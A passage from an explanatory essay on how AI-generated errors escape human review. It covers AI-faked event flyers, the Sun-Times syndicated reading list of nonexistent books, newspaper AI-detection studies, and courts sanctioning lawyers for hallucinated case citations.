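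AI probably made this kind of exaggeration easier. A new event has no photographs from previous years, so an organiser who wanted an impressive picture used to have to pay an illustrator or decorate part of the hall and photograph it. With an image generator, a picture of a magnificent market costs no more than a picture of a modest one. Customers can no longer take polished advertising as a sign that the organiser has money to spend, though it was never a very reliable one. The organisers of the Fyre Festival, a failed luxury music festival in the Bahamas in 2017, spent heavily on glossy promotion without generative AI, and their guests arrived to find disaster-relief tents.

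Some people advertise events that they know will never take place. In *AI-generated event flyers are catfishing Houstonians* (2026), Gray warned readers that a flyer they had seen on social media might be completely fake. Human review inside the business can't prevent this, because the person who would have to order the correction wants the flyer to be false. Buyers have to protect themselves, or someone outside the business has to step in.

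False pictures can also spread when nobody is selling anything. The Journal's *Tourists have flocked to a 'Christmas market' outside Buckingham Palace* describes visitors who went to see a market that never existed, after many social media accounts shared AI-generated pictures of it in several languages. Whoever made the pictures presumably knew they were fake, but many of the people who shared them may have believed the market was real. A tour company that added it to a list of winter outings would have made the same kind of mistake as Tasmania Tours, even if the pictures started as a hoax.

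It can be hard to tell exaggeration from deception. Ticket holders and workers from the Glasgow event called their Facebook group "House of Illuminati scam". Yet the company had hired actors, given them a script and put at least some props in a warehouse, none of which it needed to do if it only wanted the ticket money. Whether a sale was deceptive depends on what the organiser knew at the time. Someone who sells tickets a month ahead, sincerely expecting the special effects to arrive, is being optimistic. Optimism no longer plausibly explains the sales if the same person sees the bare warehouse the night before and keeps selling tickets with the same pictures.

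## How did unchecked AI text get into newspapers and books?

In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer printed a summer reading list in which most of the books did not exist. Unlike the event organisers in Glasgow and Cornwall, the newspapers had nothing to gain from the falsehoods. A freelance writer had used ChatGPT to make the list for King Features, a syndicator, which sells the same material to many newspapers. King Features sold it to both papers as part of a ready-made summer guide called "Heat Index". Nobody at any of these companies seems to have checked whether the books existed.

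### The Heat Index supplement

The guide was 56 pages long in the Inquirer and 64 in the Sun-Times, and much of it was harmless advice on activities like flying kites and running a lemonade stand. Its list recommended 15 books attributed to real authors, but ten of the books did not exist, including *Tidewater*, a climate novel attributed to Isabel Allende. According to Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025), the first real book was eleventh on the list, so searching for the first title online would have revealed the problem.

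The writer, Marco Buscaglia, said in 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* that he always checked AI material but had not this time. Beres and Warzel (2025), in *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, add that he did his freelance work late at night, after a day job that involved editing and proofreading for AT&T. He told them he had seen freelance rates as low as $15 for 500 words, though King Features may have paid him more. At $15, a writer who wants to earn $30 an hour has to research and write the piece in half an hour.

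Some of the guide's errors were harder to catch than the books. An article about hammocks quoted Mark Ellison, whom it called a coordinator at Great Smoky Mountains National Park. Ellison is real, works in the region and has written about hammocks, so a quick search for his name would have reassured an editor. But he told Beres and Warzel that he had never worked for the park service or communicated with Buscaglia. An editor would probably have had to contact Ellison or ask Buscaglia for the source of the quotation to catch the error.

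King Features, owned by the magazine publisher Hearst, had the next chance to check. Buscaglia said that he sent in a first draft and that the company apparently accepted it without substantive changes. In a statement quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content*, King Features said that it had a strict AI policy, that the writer had not disclosed using AI, and that it would no longer work with him. But a ban on AI can't replace fact-checking, because a writer can break the ban without telling anyone, and writers who obey it still make mistakes. An editor who looked up the books would have caught the fakes without knowing how the writer had produced them. Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*, found it unclear who at King Features was responsible for editing the material.

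At the Sun-Times, the circulation department published the guide, and the newsroom's union said its members had not known about it. Victor Lim, a vice president at Chicago Public Media, the nonprofit that owns the paper, said in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that nobody at the company had reviewed the guide. The company had not reviewed earlier inserts from King Features either. Because the inserts came from a newspaper publisher, Lim said, "we falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process for this".

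The Inquirer's newsroom did not help edit the guide either. Its publisher, Lisa Hughes, told Bauder the paper had used King Features for comics, puzzles and other material for more than 40 years. The Inquirer also had its own policy against producing content with AI, but nobody applied it to the supplement. Both newspapers still put their names on the cover, so readers had good reason to think the papers vouched for the contents.

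This is the same misunderstanding as the one between the hotel and its marketing agency, with more companies involved. King Features relied on the writer to follow its rules, and the newspapers relied on King Features to edit what it sold. The newspapers' expectation was partly sensible, because one check by the syndicator covers every buyer, while separate checks by each buyer repeat the work. But a buyer can still test what it receives. If somebody at the Sun-Times had looked up two titles picked at random from the list, they would have had about a 90% chance of finding at least one fake.

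The Inquirer printed the guide on Thursday 15 May, and the Sun-Times printed it on Sunday 18 May. A book blogger noticed the problem. Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* traces the discovery to an Instagram post on the Monday evening. By 8:44 the next morning, an executive had emailed Melissa Bell, chief executive of Chicago Public Media, who at first mistook a photograph of the list for an AI-generated joke.

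### Did staff cuts remove the check?

Two months earlier, the Sun-Times had lost about a fifth of its staff to buyouts. The journalism institute Poynter reported in March 2025 that 23 newsroom employees, more than 20% of the total, were leaving and that the company expected to save $4.2 million. South Side Weekly put the number at 30 employees, about 20% of the paper's staff. According to Axios' *Chicago Public Media buyouts* (2025), the owner was trying to close a budget gap of $3 million to $5 million.

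The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that the editors who left would have caught the fake books. The paper hadn't reviewed King Features inserts even when it had more editors. Bell approved their continued use after taking over in September 2024, well before the buyouts, and Buscaglia assembled the guide in February 2025. Keeping every editor wouldn't have helped if the circulation department still handled the inserts without showing them to the newsroom.

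Money mattered more in the decision to buy the guide. In her apology, Bell wrote that she had quickly approved the inserts without investigating them, reasoning, "Let's not sacrifice any revenue". In *What the Sun-Times’ AI blunder says about the future of journalism*, Telander quotes the line and takes it to mean that the paper put income ahead of fact-checking. Telander spent 30 years at the Sun-Times and left in the buyouts, so he is hardly neutral, but the quotation supports part of his complaint.

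Checking the guide probably wouldn't have cost much. At $40 an hour, a full working week of an editor's time would have cost $1,600, or about 3 cents a copy at the paper's paid Sunday circulation of 51,000. The hours and wage are guesses, but even three times that cost would have been less than 10 cents a copy.

The newspaper may have thought the risk was close to zero. Even then, Deming's rule would have called for an occasional inspection. ChatGPT gave freelancers a quick way to produce plausible material without research, and a newspaper that never inspected its inserts could not notice the change.

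The Sun-Times removed the guide from its electronic edition and told subscribers that it wouldn't charge them for the premium edition that contained it. According to Miller (2025), in *Sun-Times in AI flap*, it also promised to hold bought-in material to the same standards as its own. A spokesman later told Ragan that such material must now state where it comes from and must not look like the newsroom's own work. A new standards team and newsroom editors must also review it together. The paper had no such check before, but with a fifth of the staff gone, the review could easily become a formality.

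### How much AI text do newspapers print?

Similar embarrassments preceded Heat Index. In 2023 Sports Illustrated cut ties with a company that had supplied its website with articles under the names of nonexistent authors. The newspaper group Gannett had to pause an experiment with AI-written sports stories after errors came to light. A year later the Cody Enterprise, a small newspaper in Wyoming, printed false quotations in stories by an inexperienced reporter who had trusted AI. The paper's editor, quoted in Fortune (2024), said "It was my job" and took the blame for letting the quotations through.

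Scandals like these give little idea of how much AI text newspapers print, because the public hears only about the cases somebody notices. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) made a more systematic estimate in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They used RSS feeds, which are machine-readable lists of a website's new pages, to collect 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. This method missed print-only papers and most websites without a feed.

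A program called Pangram then classified the articles as human-written, AI-generated or mixed, based on their wording. It labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, so about one article in eleven appeared to contain AI text.

If the detector wrongly flagged even 5% of human-written articles, more than half of the articles it flagged would be human-written. Pangram Labs, which makes the detector, reports a false-positive rate of about 0.001% on news, but some of its employees co-wrote the study, so other evidence is more useful. A separate study by Jabarian and Imas measured 0.08%. Russell and colleagues also ran the detector on 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT, and it flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles would be false alarms.

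Some of Pangram's labels may still be wrong. On a test set of 1,000 articles, a rival detector, GPTZero, agreed with Pangram on 98.4% of the articles that Pangram labeled human-written, but on only 78.4% of those it labeled AI-generated. Russell and colleagues think the disagreements probably come from how each program treats text that is partly human and partly AI.

The detector flagged 9.3% of articles in newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% in larger ones. The gap shrinks if every newspaper counts equally, however many articles it publishes, with an average share of AI text of 8.5% in the smaller papers and 5.0% in the largest. The circulation figures mostly date from 2019 and cover only about half of the newspapers. The smaller group would also include a paper that sells 90,000 copies, which is not a small operator.

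Ownership may explain part of the difference. The detector flagged more than 15% of articles from two newspaper groups, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, but less than 1% from Hearst's newspapers. At Advance Publications it flagged 81% of weather reports. A local editor with little money may therefore be following a large parent company's decision for all its titles. A company can also print little AI text in its own papers, as Hearst appears to, and still sell other newspapers a supplement like Heat Index.

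None of these figures measures how often people checked the articles. A detector picks up patterns in wording, so it would probably flag an AI draft even if an editor had confirmed every fact and left the sentences unchanged. It would probably not flag an article by a reporter who took false claims from a chatbot and rewrote them from scratch. Mixed articles are even harder to interpret, since the AI text could be a whole paragraph of reporting or a few sentences that a program polished. Russell and colleagues draw no conclusions about how individual journalists or newspapers work.

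They came closer to measuring review when they checked the facts in 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the AI articles, compared with a false or unsupported claim in 5 of the human ones. The errors included invented quotations, wrong statistics and misdated events. A reader can't tell from a published error whether an editor missed it or nobody checked the article. The other 59 AI articles may have been carefully edited, or they may have had no errors to catch.

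Only 7 of the 200 articles flagged for AI use that Russell and colleagues examined disclosed it, and 186 of the 200 newspapers they came from had no public policy on AI. Disclosure would tell readers how the newspaper had produced the text, but not whether anyone had verified it. European law links disclosure to review by exempting AI text from a labelling duty if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

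### Publishing cases in 2026

*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of AI mishaps kept for the trade magazine Press Gazette. It includes the Mississippi Free Press, a nonprofit news outlet that published an AI-written column by an author who did not exist. The outlet became suspicious only when the supposed author submitted an invoice under a different name, which gave whoever handled it a specific detail to compare with the column.

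An editor could check that an author is real before publishing. *Mississippi Publication Accidentally Publishes AI Article* (Plagiarism Today, 2026) describes this as tedious work that editors don't usually learn to do and that many newsrooms lack the time and resources for. The check would also catch only false identities, and a real contributor can still submit AI text. In *We Got Hosed* (2026), the small literary magazine The Martello Journal says this happened to it. Its editors apologised on 3 December after an anonymous tip and their own analysis convinced them that the contributor had submitted AI text. The contributor denies it, and the journal has not published a name. Fiction and poetry may contain no false statement for an editor to find, so even a careful reading may not reveal who or what wrote them.

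The number of articles on the business website Quartz raises doubts about whether they are checked. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under one writer's name on 8 October, on subjects from dog breeds to the energy sector. Waugh puts the likely daily output at around 20,000 words, mostly rewritten from other sources. Quartz's owner, a software company, seems to care more about its newsletters than the website.

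A person reading at 250 words a minute could get through 20,000 words in 80 minutes, so the writer may well read every article before it goes up. But in an eight-hour day, the writer would have just over nine minutes for each of the 52 articles to choose the subject, prompt the AI system, read the draft, compare it with the source and publish it. That might be enough time to confirm a share price, but not to find out whether the original story was right, and a rewritten story repeats any mistake in the original. Waugh does not report a particular error, so the case is better evidence of how little time there is for review than of harm.

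The journalist Steven Rosenbaum had far more time. His book *The Future of Truth*, about how AI affects people's sense of reality, came out in May 2026. Within a week, The New York Times reported that it contained quotations made up by AI, including one attributed to the technology journalist Kara Swisher. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) writes that the book had been through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. He later found 26 quotations that did not hold up.

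Rosenbaum says that he used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and that he disclosed this in the acknowledgments. Editors and proofreaders questioned his citations and caught the obvious problems, such as web addresses that led nowhere and quotations with no source, but the errors they missed read smoothly. By his account, the AI system also "fixed" some quotations while he was editing, so an accurate quotation could later become false.

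This is Rosenbaum's own account, written to defend his reputation, and it doesn't establish how each of the 26 quotations went wrong. People clearly read the book before it went to print, but five rounds of editing for style and argument don't replace comparing the final wording of each quotation with the interview or document it came from. At ten minutes each, checking more than 400 citations would take about 67 hours, and it would have to happen after the last use of AI on the text.

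Large newsrooms also make this mistake. Tobitt's list includes a New York Times article that presented an AI-generated summary of a Canadian politician's views as a direct quotation.

### The case for AI in a thinly staffed newsroom

Without an AI-drafted story, a local editor may realistically have no story at all. If a newspaper has nobody to cover a county council, residents are worse off, even though the paper has printed nothing false. A modest number of extra errors could be acceptable in exchange for coverage that would not otherwise exist, provided that the newspaper corrects them and they aren't the kind that ruin somebody's reputation.

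Chris Quinn, editor of Cleveland.com and the Plain Dealer in Ohio, has made this argument publicly but has kept people in the process. He advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist" in October 2025 and filled the post the following January, according to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). Reporters gather the information, and the specialist uses a chatbot to turn it into an article and then fact-checks the draft. A news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database adds that the reporter reviews the story once more before publication.

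The newsroom uses the system mainly for short, simple stories from outlying counties. Slashdot's *Ohio Newspaper Removes Writing From Reporters' Jobs* reports that the newsroom could no longer staff these counties with full teams. Quinn estimates that the system saves each reporter involved one working day a week. The articles carry a note, quoted in SEJ's *An Ohio Newspaper Has A New Star Writer. It Isn’t Human*, saying that AI tools assisted and staff reviewed the result.

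Heat Index had no comparable protection. Buscaglia asked a chatbot for facts, and nobody who handled the text afterwards had independent knowledge of them. In Cleveland, the facts come from a reporter who attended the meeting or did the interview, and who can check the draft against their notes and notice if it leaves out something important. This reduces the newspaper's saving, because it employs an editor for the drafts and reporters spend time on the final reading.

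Critics object that writing is part of reporting. In Convulsions' *AI Didn't Write This*, a journalist who started in 1985 complains that AI has robbed reporters of at least half the job. Reporters often discover while writing that they forgot to ask for a date or that two accounts conflict. A chatbot may hide these problems with smooth sentences, which makes them harder for the reporter to notice in the finished article.

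Quinn's assurance that the newsroom fact-checks everything is also his own account, and testing it would require comparing error counts from before and after the change. The pressure to check less will probably grow if managers expect more stories from the extra day each reporter has gained. The newsroom also doesn't label everything it makes with AI. Poynter found no AI disclosure on two of its animated videos. Asked about the newsroom's use of AI, Quinn replied that it did not "have resources to do it any other way". That may be a good reason to let AI draft a report on a suburban council meeting, but adding a label to a video takes almost no resources.

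## Why do lawyers file AI-written citations nobody checked?

Lawyers have less freedom than newspapers to skip human review, because American courts hold whoever signs a filing responsible for checking it, no matter who or what wrote it. In hundreds of cases, courts have still caught lawyers citing decisions that an AI system made up.

### What a lawyer's signature means

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, giving the name of each case and where to find it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs or submits a document in a federal trial court certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law, which excludes invented decisions, or on a serious argument for changing that law.

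The American Bar Association, the main national organisation for US lawyers, addressed AI in Formal Opinion 512 in 2024. According to extracts quoted by Vaquill, which sells legal data, the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task, and lawyers who manage others must set clear policies on AI.

Judges have been stricter about citations. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, required whoever submits a filing to read the decisions it cites, not just confirm that they exist and are roughly on topic. An AI system can invent a case or cite a real one for something the court never decided. A lawyer can catch an invented case in a minute or so on a free website, but detecting a false account of a real case may take careful reading. The judges thought that false accounts might do more damage in the long run because lawyers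 and courts miss them more easily. Research tools built for lawyers make both mistakes too, so a more expensive subscription doesn't remove the duty to check.

These rules create a checkpoint for every filing, but it takes the form of a sign-off, which can easily become nominal.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyers, at Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, mostly worked in New York's state courts. One of them, Steven Schwartz, did the research but wasn't admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the papers.

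In the June 2023 opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*, which penalised the lawyers Schwartz and LoDuca, Judge P. Kevin Castel described how their citations went unchecked. Their firm had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, the two major legal databases, and the research service it paid for, Fastcase, gave it limited access to federal decisions. Schwartz therefore turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and took for a kind of search engine. He asked it to argue that Mata still had time to sue, then to supply supporting cases, then for more cases, and it made them up. LoDuca read the result for style and large grammatical errors. He didn't look up any of the cases or ask about the research, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years.

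The limited subscription helps explain why Schwartz used ChatGPT, but not why the fake cases reached the court. He knew of free websites where he could enter a citation and read the decision. He testified that he had looked for one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it, though it isn't certain he looked before the first filing. The judge later questioned nine citations, which would have taken 45 minutes to look up at five minutes each.

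In March 2023 Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. LoDuca passed their brief to Schwartz without reading it. In April the judge ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions. LoDuca got extra time by claiming to be on vacation, though Schwartz was the one going away. LoDuca then swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written and attached the supposed decisions. In one of them, *Varghese*, a claim about a man's death turned into a complaint about an overbooked flight. Neither lawyer told the court about ChatGPT until 25 May.

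Because Castel raised the question of penalties himself, not at Avianca's request, he could impose them only for subjective bad faith, which is more than carelessness. He reasoned that a poor inquiry might be merely unreasonable, but that LoDuca had signed after making no inquiry at all. LoDuca also knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law and had limited research tools. Schwartz had good reason to think that at least two of the cases were fake and avoided finding out. Both men also misled the court. The firm disagreed with the finding of bad faith, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

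The two lawyers and the firm together had to pay $5,000. They also had to write to Mata and to each judge named as the author of a fake decision. Castel noted that things would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it. The firm has since expanded its Fastcase subscription and arranged training on AI.

### Relying on someone else to check

LoDuca assumed that Schwartz had done the checking, much as the Chicago Sun-Times assumed that King Features had edited its summer guide. Other law firms have made similar assumptions. In *LNU v. Blanche*, a California immigration firm had unlicensed law graduates write the legal arguments in its briefs. The firm banned AI and told the writers to check their own citations. Mike Sethi signed the briefs, but he and his colleague William Rounds admitted to the Ninth Circuit that they did "not normally vet citations"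 when reviewing the writers' work. One brief cited two cases that didn't exist. The government's lawyers didn't point them out, and Rounds noticed them only while preparing for the hearing.

The review was nominal because a licensed lawyer looked at every brief but didn't check whether the cited cases existed. The ban on AI may have contributed by giving the lawyers a reason not to suspect anything. The firm now employs a licensed lawyer to read every brief the graduates write.

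In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a dispute between siblings over an Oregon winery, one lawyer's role was largely a formality. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reports that Joanne Couvrette's lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, was based in San Diego and had no Oregon licence, so a Portland lawyer, Tim Murphy, joined the case as local counsel. Three briefs filed for Couvrette contained 15 references to nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. The other side said she had probably used AI to draft them herself, and her lawyers offered no evidence to the contrary. Murphy defended himself by telling a reporter that he "did not write, review, research, sign or submit" the briefs, but the judge penalised him for his lack of involvement.

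In England, a very junior barrister and Haringey Law Centre, which gives free legal help in north London, relied on five fictitious cases in a claim against the local council. The New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports that the solicitors called them "minor citation errors". The judge couldn't establish that AI had produced the citations, but he referred the legal team to their regulators and ordered them to pay wasted costs. Legal IT Insider's *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI* (2025) reports that a solicitor, assisted by a paralegal, instructed the barrister, so at least three people could have looked up the cases.

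Two senior judges then considered whether to start proceedings for contempt of court. In the High Court of Justice's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), they dealt with the matter alongside an unrelated claim against Qatar National Bank, and decided against contempt proceedings in both cases. But according to the New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025), they told heads of barristers' chambers and law firm partners to take "practical and effective measures" to make sure that everyone understands their duties when using AI. In future hearings of this sort, the court will ask whether those leaders did so. That puts some of the responsibility on the people who decide how much time a junior lawyer has for checking.

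Kingsley Napley's *Judgment handed down in “fake cases” judicial review* (2025) records that the firm represented the law centre free of charge. Lawyers for much larger organisations make these mistakes too. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a lawyer for the federal government relied on page 296 of a decision that ends on page 295.

### What Charlotin's database counts

The most widely used record of these cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It lists decisions from around the world in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations. It leaves out accusations that no court accepted, with a few exceptions that Charlotin judges individually. It also leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed and those that a court addressed without mentioning AI.

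On 12 October 2026 the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the US. Vaquill downloaded it that day and counted 885 US cases involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The lawyer cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Vaquill and Charlotin both sell products that benefit from concern about fake citations, but anyone can download the data and repeat the count.

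The legal databases have similar totals. In early June 2026, when Charlotin had 1,058 American cases, LexisNexis had put warnings about suspect citations on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797, according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Both companies had earlier loaded the text of the fake *Varghese* decision into their own databases, with links to the other fake cases it cited, for a brief period after Castel attached it to his opinion as a cautionary example.

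Most of the American entries in the total of 2,184 don't involve lawyers, and some record only a warning, so the total is not the number of lawyers that courts have punished, though it is often misread that way. Of the 587 US lawyer entries, Vaquill found that 116 had a professional sanction and 158 had a dollar figure above $1. The median of those dollar figures was $3,000, and they include both fines and orders to pay the other side's legal fees.

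### Fines, fees, suspensions and lost cases

A fine can be very small. Duane Morris' *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes a lawyer who had to pay $250, although the judge also threw out the motion and referred the lawyer to a conduct committee. The fine in *Couvrette* was $15,500. According to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), the judge took the formula for it from an earlier Oregon appeal. Mealey's *Oregon Appeals Court Sanctions Attorney Over Fake Cites, Quotes* (2025) reports that the lawyer in that appeal paid $2,000 for two fake citations and one fake quotation. Both fines work out to $500 per fake citation and $1,000 per fake quotation.

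Orders to pay the other side's legal fees can cost lawyers far more than fines. In *Couvrette*, the fees came to $94,704.38, of which Murphy had to pay 15%, or about $14,200, according to Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026). With the $15,500 fine, the total was $110,204.38, the largest penalty among the database's US entries. The next largest, $85,567.75 in *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, consisted entirely of fee awards, according to Vaquill. A fee award brings the lawyer's loss closer to the harm because it charges the lawyer for work the fake citations caused, but it doesn't cover the court's time. Oregon's chief justice, Meagan Flynn, said that time spent on fabricated arguments "comes at the expense of other cases", according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026).

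Judges can also suspend lawyers from practising in their courts or remove them from a case. The Ninth Circuit suspended Sethi and Rounds from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi case in which both sides cited invented authorities, the judge removed all four lawyers and barred two of them from the district for two years, according to the law firm Steptoe. State licensing authorities can act separately. Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse* reports that California's State Bar Court suspended a lawyer for 30 days and imposed a year's probation over a single filing. The court accepted as a mitigating circumstance that the lawyer had been caring for an ailing father at the time.

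Sometimes the client suffers most. The judge in *Couvrette* permanently dismissed the claims, ending Couvrette's $12 million lawsuit, though the client may have been partly to blame. *Would you hire the lawyer who just got sanctioned for using AI?* (Smyth, 2026) describes an Alabama family that had less to do with its lawyer's mistake but lost an appeal over a trust because the lawyer had cited nonexistent cases. A client in that position may have a claim against the lawyer, but it is worth only what the lawyer or an insurer can pay. Courts don't always reject a client's case over fake citations, and the immigrants in *LNU v. Blanche* won their appeal despite them.

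How a lawyer behaves after someone finds the error often affects the penalty. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026), writing for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, described a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Heather Hersh, the lawyer who signed it, was defending a colleague whom a trial judge had penalised for suing without a proper investigation. She told the court that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, and named several websites. The judges searched the free ones and found none of the quotations. Hersh then admitted using AI, but said she had used it only to organise her arguments. The judges didn't believe that claim. They fined her $2,500 and wrote that a franker answer would probably have led to a lighter penalty.

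A law firm in another Oregon case promptly admitted to two fake citations, took steps to put things right and received no penalty, according to NWSidebar. Such leniency encourages lawyers to correct errors before the other side wastes more time on them. But it also weakens the incentive to check citations before filing, because a lawyer who plans to apologise quickly can expect little or no penalty.

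### Certification rules

After *Mata*, the Fifth Circuit considered requiring filers to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had checked the AI text for accuracy. Elrod recounts that the court received 13 comments, many of which argued that existing rules already required accurate filings. The court dropped the proposal and put a reminder on its website instead. Florida's Supreme Court, however, amended the state's court rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", the UNC Law Library reports.

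Florida's wording is better for a firm where one person writes and another signs, because the signer may not know whether the writer used AI. Sethi said he had believed that his firm's writers obeyed the ban. A lawyer with that belief could honestly certify that nobody had used AI, but would need someone to look up the cases before honestly certifying that they existed.

A lawyer can sign a certificate in seconds, though, without spending the hours it can take to check the citations. LoDuca's filing in *Mata* already included a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that its contents were true, and he signed it without looking up a case. A new certificate may prompt a lawyer who had forgotten to check, and it makes ignorance a weaker excuse later. It probably does little to stop a lawyer who signs whatever a trusted colleague brings in.

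Some courts require certification only after they find or suspect fake citations. The Ninth Circuit ordered every lawyer at Sethi's firm to state in all filings for two years whether they had used AI, and to swear that they had personally reviewed the document and that its citations were real. In *Witkins v. McGreevy*, the Oregon Supreme Court made the people who had filed a suspect petition confirm each citation under penalty of perjury. This approach spares careful lawyers the extra paperwork, but it doesn't prevent the first bad filing.

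Other orders are meant to change how the firm works. A federal judge in Maine told a lawyer to create "clear procedures" at her firm to prevent a repeat, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). Alabama's Supreme Court barred the lawyer in the trust case from filing there again unless another lawyer also signed, Smyth reports. A second lawyer who reads the citations would be a real check, but a sole practitioner has to find and probably pay that person. *Couvrette* also shows that a second lawyer can be involved in name only.

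### Do the penalties deter lawyers?

When *Mata* made headlines in 2023, the blogger Simon Willison hoped the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. In a 2025 post about Charlotin's database, he called that hope naive. Since then, the number of recorded cases and the size of the largest penalties have kept growing.

This doesn't prove that penalties have no effect, because the recorded number depends on how many lawyers use AI, how often they fail to check it, and how often a court notices and writes about the result. If lawyers filed ten times as many AI-assisted documents in 2026 as in 2024, and courts became two and a half times as likely to record a fake citation, the count would rise 25-fold without lawyers becoming any more careless. The actual rise, from 14 to 361, was about 26-fold. Nobody knows the true figures for AI use or detection, so penalties may have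 made lawyers more careful and kept the count from rising even further.

The largest penalties have grown, but the typical case hasn't necessarily become more costly. In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, Langham (2026) used Charlotin's data up to 27 July and found monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 American cases from 2025 and 58 of 668 from 2026, so the share fell from 19% to 9%. Part of the fall may be temporary, because courts often ask for an explanation first and impose a fine months later. The figures also include people without lawyers. Still, they don't show that courts have become steadily more willing to fine people.

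Financial penalties alone may be too small to make checking worthwhile. Of the American entries involving lawyers, 27% have a dollar figure. If the lawyers in those entries each paid the median of $3,000, the average across all the entries would be about $810. The lawyer in the earlier example has a 20% chance of a serious error in each AI-drafted filing. If courts caught every error, a full check costing $500 would save that lawyer about $145 in penalties on average, and a quick check costing $83, which only confirms that the cases exist, would save about $97. Courts miss some errors, which lowers these savings, but a few very large awards pull the average payment above the median, which raises them.

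For many lawyers, the prospect of losing work is probably a stronger reason to check. The Ninth Circuit ordered Sethi and Rounds to send its decision to their clients, their opponents and the judge in every pending case. Someone deciding whether to hire or keep them can now take it into account. Like a suspension, such an order can penalize lawyers even if a court couldn't collect a fine from them.

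A personal warning doesn't always work. In June 2025, less than a year before the *Fletcher* decision, another judge found that Hersh had acted recklessly in a different case. That judge imposed no fine but warned that similar conduct would probably bring one, according to Elrod. After the Ninth Circuit ordered Sethi to explain himself, he corrected fake citations in another case without telling the court that they were fake. These examples are a biased sample, though, because a lawyer who takes a warning seriously doesn't appear in a second court opinion.

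### People without lawyers

People who represent themselves account for 59% of the database's American entries. Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed the data for Stanford Law School, says they rely on free or cheap AI tools because most Americans can't afford a lawyer (quoted by Willison). Ten hours with a lawyer who charges $250 an hour would cost $2,500, about as much as ten years of a $20-a-month AI subscription.

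Rule 11 also applies to these litigants, but they have no licence to suspend, and many have little money to pay fines. *If You Can Afford ChatGPT, You Can Afford Sanctions for Filing Motions* (2025), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reports that Judge F. Kay Behm acknowledged a fine may not work on people who qualified to have their court fees waived. The judge had asked the litigants what they spent on AI, and one was paying about $20 a month for ChatGPT. Behm took this as evidence that he could afford to pay something. Other judges are more lenient. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes a bankruptcy appeal in Washington state in which the judge declined to penalise a man partly because he was representing himself, though nobody had accused him of inventing cases.

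Stronger penalties would probably change less for people who represent themselves than for lawyers. They already have good reason to get the citations right, because a fake case puts their own claim at risk rather than a client's. Those who file fakes probably don't know that the tool makes things up or don't know how to check. A warning on the court's filing page could help with the first problem. Free sites such as Google Scholar and CourtListener let anyone see whether a case exists, but it takes some legal knowledge to tell whether a real decision supports the argument or whether a later court has overruled it.

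## Is a business bound by what its unsupervised chatbot tells customers?

A customer expects a chatbot to answer within seconds, while a lawyer has days to check a brief before filing it. Having a person approve each answer first would make the chatbot pointless. Instead, a business can decide beforehand what the chatbot may deal with, have an employee take over difficult conversations, or read the transcripts afterwards.

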